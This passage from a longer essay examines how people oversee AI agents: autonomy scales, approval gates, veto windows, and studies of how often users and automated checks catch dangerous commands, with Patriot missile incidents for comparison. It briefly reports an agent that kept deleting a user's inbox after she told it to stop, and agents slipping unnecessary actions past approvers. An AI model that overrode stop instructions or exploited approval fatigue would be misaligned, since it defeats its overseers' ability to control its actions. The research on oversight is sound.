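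At L5 she is an observer. She makes the request and gets back a finished report with code and figures. In between, she can read a log of the agent's actions and turn it off with an emergency switch, but she can't advise it. When the agent gets stuck, it keeps trying or finds another route. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such an agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest possible exceptions for work so complex that a user would only add mistakes, and for closed test environments where the agent can't affect anything outside.

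Much of the difference between L2 and L3 lies in how the user can intervene. At L2 she can change the work herself, while at L3 she depends on the agent to understand her comments and act on them. This gives her less control at L3, even if she speaks to the agent just as often.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and capability, which people often confuse with it. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for an AI agent depends heavily on its tools. Capability is how well the agent performs, usually on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent with dozens of tools and excellent test scores may have little autonomy because its developers make it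 consult the user before each action.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers needn't raise it whenever a better model comes out. The Lisbon booking supports this, because the product's designer chose which calls waited for the traveller's approval. In practice autonomy and capability will tend to rise together, because people are more willing to leave an agent alone if it seldom fails. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and claim only that it doesn't determine it.

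Other scales combine the two. A survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their first level is a system that can do a single automated task, and their fifth is one that can do every task without oversight. An agent that does one narrow job without oversight, like the calculator agent, fits neither level. The survey adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

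Two frameworks for companies side with Feng and colleagues. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades "allowed autonomy", which depends on how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades how independently an agent may proceed with an action, separately from whether it may take part in the action at all. Both use the label A2, but they define it differently. In the first framework, an A2 agent only makes suggestions and people do everything else, while in the second it acts once it has the necessary approval. A manager who reads that a product is "rated A2" therefore needs to know which framework was used.

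Feng and colleagues also propose a test, which they call an assisted evaluation. The tester first picks a pass mark, such as 90% of a set of tasks, and runs the agent without any help. If it passes, it is L5. If it fails, a user joins in and gives only approvals and refusals, as at L4. If it still fails, she gives it the sort of feedback an L3 agent would get, and so on down until it passes. (They would like outside bodies to use such tests in certifying an agent's maximum level.)

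This would be a good way to find out how much help an agent needs, but the amount depends on the agent's capability. If the pass mark rises from 90% to 99%, an agent may drop from L5 to L3 with no change to its design. A poor agent that gives users no way to step in would fail every round, yet it meets the definition of L5. To measure autonomy as a design decision, a tester would also have to observe the agent in normal use and record when it stops, what it asks, and what the user can do when it doesn't ask.

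### Matching the two scales

| Ten-level scale | Nearest user role | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no help | None | Even at L1 there is an agent on call |
| 2–4: suggests | L1, operator | An L1 agent also does small jobs on request, such as a literature search |
| 5: acts on approval | L1 if every action waits, L4 if only some do | The ten-level scale ignores how often the agent asks |
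| 6: acts unless vetoed | None | In no role does silence count as consent after a set time |
| 7: acts, then reports | L2 to L4 between consultations, L5 if the user can't intervene | A report after one action may allow her to steer the next |
| 8–9: acts, may report | L5, observer | An L5 user can read the log whenever she likes, which is closest to level 8 |
| 10: acts regardless | L5, observer | L5 includes a log and an off-switch, and level 10 includes neither |
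| None | L2, collaborator, and L3, consultant | The ten levels don't cover sharing out the work or giving advice along the way |

Approval is the hardest arrangement to match between the two scales. An agent that asks before every action is at level 5 of the old scale. On the new scale, the user of an L4 agent is called an "approver", but an L4 agent asks only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues say that an agent which must consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy, so L1 is closer. But an L1 user also plans the work, so no role quite fits an agent that plans the whole job itself and then asks permission for every step.

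The ten levels describe how a single decision is made, while the roles describe the working relationship over a whole task, including who plans it and who can take over. An approval can therefore be level 5 wherever it occurs but belong to different roles, depending on that relationship.

The name "copilot" is also a poor guide to whether a product only suggests actions. Feng and colleagues say the metaphor suits L1 and give Microsoft Copilot as an example, whereas Falconer's co-pilots may also act on approval or after a veto window. Microsoft tells users in *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* that they can automate tasks with Copilot but remain responsible for reviewing and approving the work, which goes beyond suggestion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, lists Microsoft Copilot Studio among the platforms whose agents often run at L3 to L5 once deployed.

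The missing veto window affects Falconer's forecast more directly. Suppose a researcher tests the forecast by sorting agents into the five roles. An agent that announces a purchase and waits ten minutes could go under L4, because the user can refuse, or under L5, because the purchase needs nothing from her. Choosing L4 would count in favour of the forecast, while choosing L5 would count against it. The levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* don't help either, because they go straight from action after approval to independent action within limits.

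### One email agent, four actions

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop gives an agent access to the shop's mailbox and sets it up like this.

| Action | Setting | Ten-level scale | Five-role scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens and sorts each message on arrival, and keeps a log she can consult | 8 | L5 |
| Draft | Writes one reply, which she can change or ignore | 4 | L1 |
| Send | Sends the reply if she says yes | 5 | L4, if the agent asks about little else |
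| Delete | Lists old newsletters at noon and deletes them at five unless she objects | 6 | No match |

The agent as a whole has no single level. The four numbers average 5.75, which doesn't describe any of the agent's actions. Its highest level is for reading, where a mistake might put a complaint in the wrong folder. The levels for the actions that could do the most harm, here probably sending and deleting, are a better measure of how much say the owner has.

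One action can have several levels. She might let the agent answer questions about opening hours and report afterwards (level 7), but require her approval for any reply that promises a refund (level 5). She might let it delete newsletters, which stay in a bin for 30 days, but want to delete customers' orders herself. The level can also change in practice while the rule stays the same. If she goes on holiday for a fortnight without her phone, deleting newsletters formally stays at level 6, but nobody is there to object, so it is in effect level 7, with a report she will read when she gets home.

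Practitioners give similar advice. In *Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser advises companies to set the autonomy level for each kind of action, such as reading data or deleting records, according to how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises software engineers to ask what level a task deserves and what checks would justify it. Neither presents this as a research finding, but the furniture shop case suggests why it makes sense.

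The five roles are harder to apply in this way because they describe whole tasks. If the task is "keep the inbox under control", the owner is roughly an approver, which is the L4 role. But an L4 user lists in advance which actions need permission, so different actions within the task have different levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which uses the five roles, found that most agents operate across a range of them.

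### The case against a single line

Sheridan, who devised the ten levels, is among those who have expressed doubts about them. He remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. In 2018 he wrote that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) report. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been an unproductive basis for planning development.

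Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who set out an approach called coactive design in 2014, object that levels of autonomy treat work as something to hand over in pieces, even though people and machines doing a job together depend on each other throughout. They argue that designers should start with those dependencies and make sure each side can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

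For example, suppose a customer's sofa is late. The agent can write to the customer without the business owner's help, but only the owner knows that the driver has called in sick, so the agent needs her information more than her permission. Two approval screens can also both be at level 5 even if one shows only a "send" button and the other shows the reply, the order and the delivery date the agent has assumed. Only the second gives her a good chance of noticing that the date is wrong. The ten levels don't record this difference, though it matters a great deal for the knowledge condition of a centaur arrangement.

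A different objection comes from Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a single line from human control to automation makes designers think that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots that allow more precise incisions |
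| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

He thinks designers should usually aim for the top right. Exceptions include airbags, which have to open before anyone could approve it, and piano playing, which people want to do themselves. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. To prevent excessive human control, he approves of ovens that keep the door locked during a very hot cleaning cycle.

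With a surgical robot, the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine makes the movement more precise, so automation is low for deciding and high for doing. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages can describe this difference, which makes the robot a weaker objection to the ten-level scale than it seems. Shneiderman knows about the stages but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to the 2000 paper, which presents its model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

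The finance director is a better case for him. Her agent pays invoices without asking, so each payment is at level 7 or 8. If a second firm's agent paid invoices in the same way, but nobody could see the running totals, change a supplier's limit or halt the payments, each payment would still be at the same level. The firms differ in how much control people have over the agent as a whole, which neither the levels nor the stages capture because both are applied to one decision at a time.

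Shneiderman also rejects Johnson's idea of computers as teammates and says computers should support human activity instead. This dispute may matter less than it sounds for the design of an approval screen, since both want the person to be able to see what the machine is doing and steer it.

### The defenders' reply

In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the 2000 model, defends the levels as useful for prediction. He combines levels and stages into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine has more authority or takes over the later stages, deciding and acting. A higher degree should improve performance when things go normally and reduce the person's workload, but it should also leave the person less aware of the situation and worse at stepping in when the automation fails.

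He gives two reasons for the loss of awareness. People rely too much on a system that usually works, and they remember actions less well if they didn't come up with them. An agent that sends its own replies would save the furniture shop's owner time, but when a customer rings to complain about a promised refund, the owner would have to look up what the shop had promised. A scale that predicts such trade-offs is useful to a designer even if it leaves a lot out.

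Wickens admits that the evidence for these predictions is mixed. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that a higher degree of automation could improve routine performance without necessarily making people worse at handling failures, perhaps because of good displays and training in what to do when the system goes wrong. This qualifies the defence, since two systems at the same level can have different results depending on what the person can see, which is close to Johnson's point.

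*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which people had less work and were more aware of the situation when the computer took over the choice between options. Performance improved only slightly, however. When person and computer generated the options jointly, they did significantly worse than either did alone. These results also don't fit the simple version well. The division of work made measurable differences, as the defenders say, but not always in the expected direction.

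The argument continued in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with a paper by David Kaber on the assumptions behind such frameworks, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber wanted fuller accounts of how people respond to each level before designers build on them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying his model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of these concerns.

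Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of what a system is doing, takes a middle position. Her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* present the level of autonomy as one design choice among several. She also describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. The shop owner's approval gate could therefore stay at level 5 while her attention declines, and after 400 good drafts in a row, she may well approve the next one unread.

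## Suggestion and approval before action

The furniture shop's owner could do without the approval button. The agent would leave each reply in her drafts folder, and she would open it, correct it and send it herself. That would be a suggestion because she acts herself, whereas at an approval gate the agent acts once she approves.

Code completion is a familiar kind of suggestion. As a programmer types, the software suggests the next few words or lines in grey. She can press a key to insert them or keep typing to dismiss them. Either way, the program doesn't run until she runs it.

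The distinction between suggestion and approval hardly matters for a single email, but it matters more when the action is large or the agent holds dangerous permissions. A clerk who types a supplier's account number into a transfer form may notice that it has changed since last month, whereas approving a payment takes one click whether it is for £20 or £20,000. An agent that only drafts also doesn't need the power to send or pay, while an agent that acts after approval already has that power and is restrained by the approval gate.

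Some people therefore choose to do the riskiest steps by hand. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the whole C drive, asks why a deletion is necessary and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. Another would rather install drivers and change system settings without the agent. The drawback is that the person's speed limits the work.

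### Inside an approval gate

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon has set her agent to ask before it spends money.

1. Proposal. The model writes a tool call to pay the airline £212 with her card. The product's rules require approval for payments, so it holds the call.
2. Display. She sees a description of the call. Some products show little more than "Allow this action?", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. A better screen would give the amount, the flight times and the fact that the fare is not refundable.
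3. Answer. She can say yes or no, or edit the call, for instance by switching to a refundable fare. Many products also offer "yes, and don't ask again". If she says no without giving a reason, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which here would be the difference between "not this flight" and "don't fly".
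4. Execution. The agent should do exactly what she approved. If the fare has risen to £231 in the meantime, her yes no longer covers it, and the product should ask again. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, make this one of their design principles.

The third step gives her control, but she has no reason to refuse if the screen in the second step doesn't show that the flight lands after her meeting.

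### Every action, the whole plan or only the risky steps

Coding agents have tended to ask for approval before nearly every action. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it prevents people from starting a large task and leaving it to run. In August 2026, the company began replacing these prompts with an automated check by default.

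ChatGPT agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf, asks much less often. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promises that the agent will ask permission before "actions of consequence". The agent might compare ten shops and fill a basket by itself, but it needs the user's approval at checkout. On certain sites, it also has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, browser agents commonly ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments, though Perplexity's Comet doesn't stop for approval once the user has given it a task.

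A user can also approve an agent's plan and then let the agent carry it out, as with the coding agent Devin.

| What needs a yes | How often the person decides | What can get past her |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Dozens or hundreds of times a day | One bad step among many good ones, or a series of steps that look harmless one at a time |
| The whole plan | Once, before the work starts | Details that the plan left out, and departures from it |
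| Risky classes of action | A few times per task | Risky steps that nobody classed as risky |

Hossain and colleagues give an example of steps that each look harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Midway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report". Later it asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user approves, and the agent sends the raw rows she had forbidden it to share. Approving every action doesn't protect her, because the evidence that the report contains raw rows appeared several steps earlier.

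Someone has to decide which classes of action are risky, and that could be the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven went further, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

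The people who approved everything blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions, and those with the AI filter blocked 53.9%. The rule-writers blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and when the requests came they approved two-thirds of them. (The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended.)

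An approval in this study isn't always a mistake, however. When the agent offered to ring the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved the call. Nobody had asked for it, but they may have been glad of it. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. So they did distinguish between requests, at least over a session of 18 actions described in plain English.

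### Stops that the agent starts itself

An approval gate is part of the product, so it works whether or not the model finds a reason to stop. An agent may also stop without a gate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop.

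| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. In more than a third, the agent offered the person a choice, much as Althöfer had when he picked between two chess computers' moves. If the agent proposes two ways of storing customers' addresses, neither may be dangerous, but the shop owner knows that half her customers have a separate delivery address. Choosing between the two lets her use that knowledge, which she would rarely mention if asked only to approve or reject a single command.

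Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic thinks this shows that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the model may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A count of stops also omits the times when the agent should have stopped and didn't.

Such stops can't replace a gate because of those omissions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, whereas a gate in the software would have blocked the first deletion until she approved it.

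### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate means many people are approving by reflex.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving commands without reading them carefully, though they may be. If 3% of the commands were objectionable, someone who read every one carefully would also approve 97%.

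The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. A safe plan might still add a feature the user doesn't need or leave out a file she cares about. Rejecting it disrupts little, since the agent has changed nothing yet and can revise it, so many of the rejections are probably requests for changes. Refusing a command holds up work that she wants done. Plans also arrive less often and in ordinary sentences, and some users asked for a plan because they intended to read it. The 39% does show that people are willing to say no when they have a view on the question.

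Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Among the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access to the computer. These answers are self-reported, so people were probably less careful than they said. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

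Impatience can also lead users to turn off later approval prompts. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A 97% approval rate therefore leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt.

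### The planted command

Anthropic ran the equivalent of slipping the clerk a duplicate invoice. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

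The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. The other two numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
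| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could block a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop alone, but 76 points more than the person would.

The person adds so little partly because she tends to miss the same commands as the check. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps both tend to miss commands that don't look very dangerous.

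The result also depends on whether the person or the check makes the final decision. Suppose a product used the check only to warn the person, who could overrule it. If she approved the same commands as in the study, only 137 would remain blocked, fewer than if she had worked alone. A warning would surely make her look more carefully, but the testers never saw one, so the study couldn't measure the size of this effect.

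Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Still, the decline fits the idea that people tire of approving.

The 17% is more informative than the decline because about five out of six testers approved the command before they had much time to get bored. Fatigue within the session therefore can't be the main explanation. The testers may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work, not understood the command, or not cared because the computer and the code belonged to someone else.

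That last possibility is the study's biggest weakness. People might read more carefully when their own database is at risk, and 30.8% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more alert, or it could have persuaded them that the organisers wouldn't let anything bad happen. The test also differed from ordinary work because the vendor replaced the agent's actual proposal with a single planted command. An agent's real mistakes are usually related to the task, which might make them easier to overlook.

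Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making the check the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked during the study, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and reported more misses.

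Some evidence from real work is consistent with the study. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. But people chose which method to use, and those who approved by hand may have had riskier tasks.

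In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That seems right. The 13.6% catch rate may not carry over exactly to people working on their own projects, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

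Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer who knows that one important change is coming, and who understands the system it affects, has much more time and reason to read it than a tester has to read her fiftieth prompt of the session.

### Making approval informative

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox is a closed workspace where an agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. The agent needs permission only to reach beyond it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but adds that a sandbox protects people only if someone has set its boundaries correctly.

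The system in *Options, Not Clicks* also narrows permissions by limiting "Always Allow" to, for example, one folder or email addresses at one company. In the experiment, every lasting permission that people granted through this system had such a limit, whereas the ordinary button gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. The limit therefore reduces the access people grant when they click "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt.

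However, people don't always make better approval decisions when they get fewer prompts. The rule-writers in Yan's study received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved a larger share of the unnecessary actions that reached them. They also felt no less in control than the other groups.

An agent that submits a plan for approval can ask less often and ask a better question. The shop owner could approve a plan to answer every message about a late delivery, give the new date, promise no refunds and leave angry customers to her. The agent would then come back only when a message didn't fit the plan. She can judge the plan from what she knows of her business, without reading any commands. But she is approving only what the agent intends to do, so the date it gives could still be wrong. Checkpoints along the way would help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which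 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

Where a single action still needs approval, the person should see what it will do, which the text of a command often doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes a standard command that begins with "make clean". A separate file defines what "clean" means, so in one project the command deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. Even a very attentive user couldn't tell from the approval prompt which of these would happen.

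*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports involving agents and finds that an uninformative approval prompt contributed to 31 of the incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, often to avoid the prompts.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better screens lead to better decisions. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe.

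| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

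In the auditor's case, the statement described an attachment that came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send him. It didn't include whether sending the attachment broke the rules, so the volunteer still had to check the statement against the instruction to send only totals.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but after adjustment its effect lay between 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals and 3.8 points more, so it could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with the statement and seven of 30 with the log.

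Better screens also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the plain description would take someone about 27 minutes and the consequence statement about 55. The volunteers' mental workload scores also rose, from 27.3 to 43.0. Few people would put up with that for every command, so informative prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them.

Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. Someone at work may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. This difference may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts, did so much worse than the volunteers who saw only a short description.

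A preview is also useful only if it predicts an action's effects accurately. Wu and colleagues avoid the need to predict by running each command in an isolated environment and recording what it changes. The system keeps the changes if the approver accepts them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Their approver is an AI model, but a person could also read a list of the files that a command had deleted. Emails and payments can't be tested this way because they affect people outside that environment. The approval screen can therefore show the traveller only the price, the flight times and whether she can cancel the ticket.

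## Veto windows, interruption and reversal

Even with a good approval screen, the agent has to wait for an answer. If the traveller is on a train without a signal, the agent can't buy her ticket, and the fare may go up. Under a veto window, her silence counts as approval, so the agent can buy the ticket if she doesn't object in time.

With a veto window, the agent announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects (level 6 of the ten-level scale). People easily confuse this with interruption and reversal. Interruption means stopping or redirecting an agent that is already at work. The agent hasn't announced a particular action or given a deadline for objections, so the person has to be watching. A reversal window opens only after the action has happened.

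| | What alerts the person | How long she has | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A request | Usually as long as she likes | The action doesn't happen |
| Veto window | An announcement | Until the clock runs out | The action happens |
| Interruption | Whatever she sees while watching | Until the agent finishes | The agent carries on |
| Reversal window | A report, or the consequences | Until undoing stops working | The action stands |

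### An email, a ticket and a database

Many email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the sender clicks "send" and offer to "undo" it. Undoing cancels a message that hasn't left yet, so it isn't a reversal. If the furniture shop's agent sends replies this way and shows the owner each one when the delay starts, she has a veto window. Without that notice, the delay is useless, because she can't object to a message she doesn't know about. Once the customer has read the email, the owner can only send a correction.

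If the traveller's ticket is refundable, she ends up with it if she says nothing, just as she would with a veto window, but the airline has her money in the meantime. If a refund takes two weeks, she may not be able to afford the right flight while she waits. The agent's designer can build a veto window into the product, but this reversal window depends on the airline offering refunds.

The owner of a database may be able to veto, reverse or interrupt a deletion, depending on how the agent carries it out. If the agent announces at noon that it will delete the customer records at five, she has a five-hour veto window. If it deletes them immediately but a backup survives for 30 days, she has a 30-day reversal window. If the deletion takes ten minutes, she can interrupt it after four, but she may be left with only part of the database.

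According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing the Escape key stops the current tool call, but completed file changes remain and nothing can undo an action outside the computer. A typed message takes effect later, because Claude receives it only after the running tool calls finish. Someone who types "don't delete that" during a deletion may therefore be too late.

### The chance of stopping a bad action

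A simple model of a veto window multiplies three chances:

chance of stopping a bad action = chance of noticing it in time × chance of recognising it as bad, once noticed × chance of stopping it before the clock runs out, once recognised

Suppose a person notices 80% of announcements in time, recognises half of the bad ones she notices, and stops 90% of those. She stops 36% of bad actions (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). At an approval gate, the same person would stop 50%, because a request she misses or answers late doesn't go through, so only her ability to recognise a bad action matters.

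The chance of noticing a bad action depends heavily on workload. If an agent announces 40 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to review, a person who does nothing else can review at most 30 of them. Unless she can tell in advance which ones deserve attention, she will miss at least a quarter of the bad actions. If she also recognised bad actions no more often than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the planted commands, she would stop at most about one in ten.

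A longer window only postpones this problem. If she reviews the actions in order, she falls 20 minutes further behind every hour. She starts to miss a ten-minute window after about 25 minutes, and a one-hour window after nearly three hours. A long window does help if the agent is busy only in the morning, since she can catch up after lunch.

She could also get through all 40 by reading faster, at 90 seconds each, but she would probably recognise fewer of the bad ones. The chances in the model therefore aren't independent, and improving one may worsen another. An approval gate with the same workload would leave ten actions an hour waiting, which is safer but may annoy customers.

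### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has had something close to a veto window for decades. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes: semi-automatic, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, says the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects to mistake for a target.

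During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Three aircrew died.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

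The British inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about.
- The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace.
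- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

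According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, although people sometimes describe the incident as an automatic system firing while its operators failed to object. The crew's position was closer to an approval gate with a one-minute limit. They noticed the threat and had time to act, but they couldn't recognise it as a mistake from the information they had. A veto window with the same screen and time limit would have given them no better chance. Waiting also seemed dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

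The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter later in the campaign is a clearer case of a bad default. Hawley says that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, the commanders put an approval gate in front of the veto window.

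Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18. The director had approved the launch without realising it, and after his order only an objection could have prevented it.

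The inquiries disagreed about how far to blame individuals. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in blaming the system, but other official findings support him.

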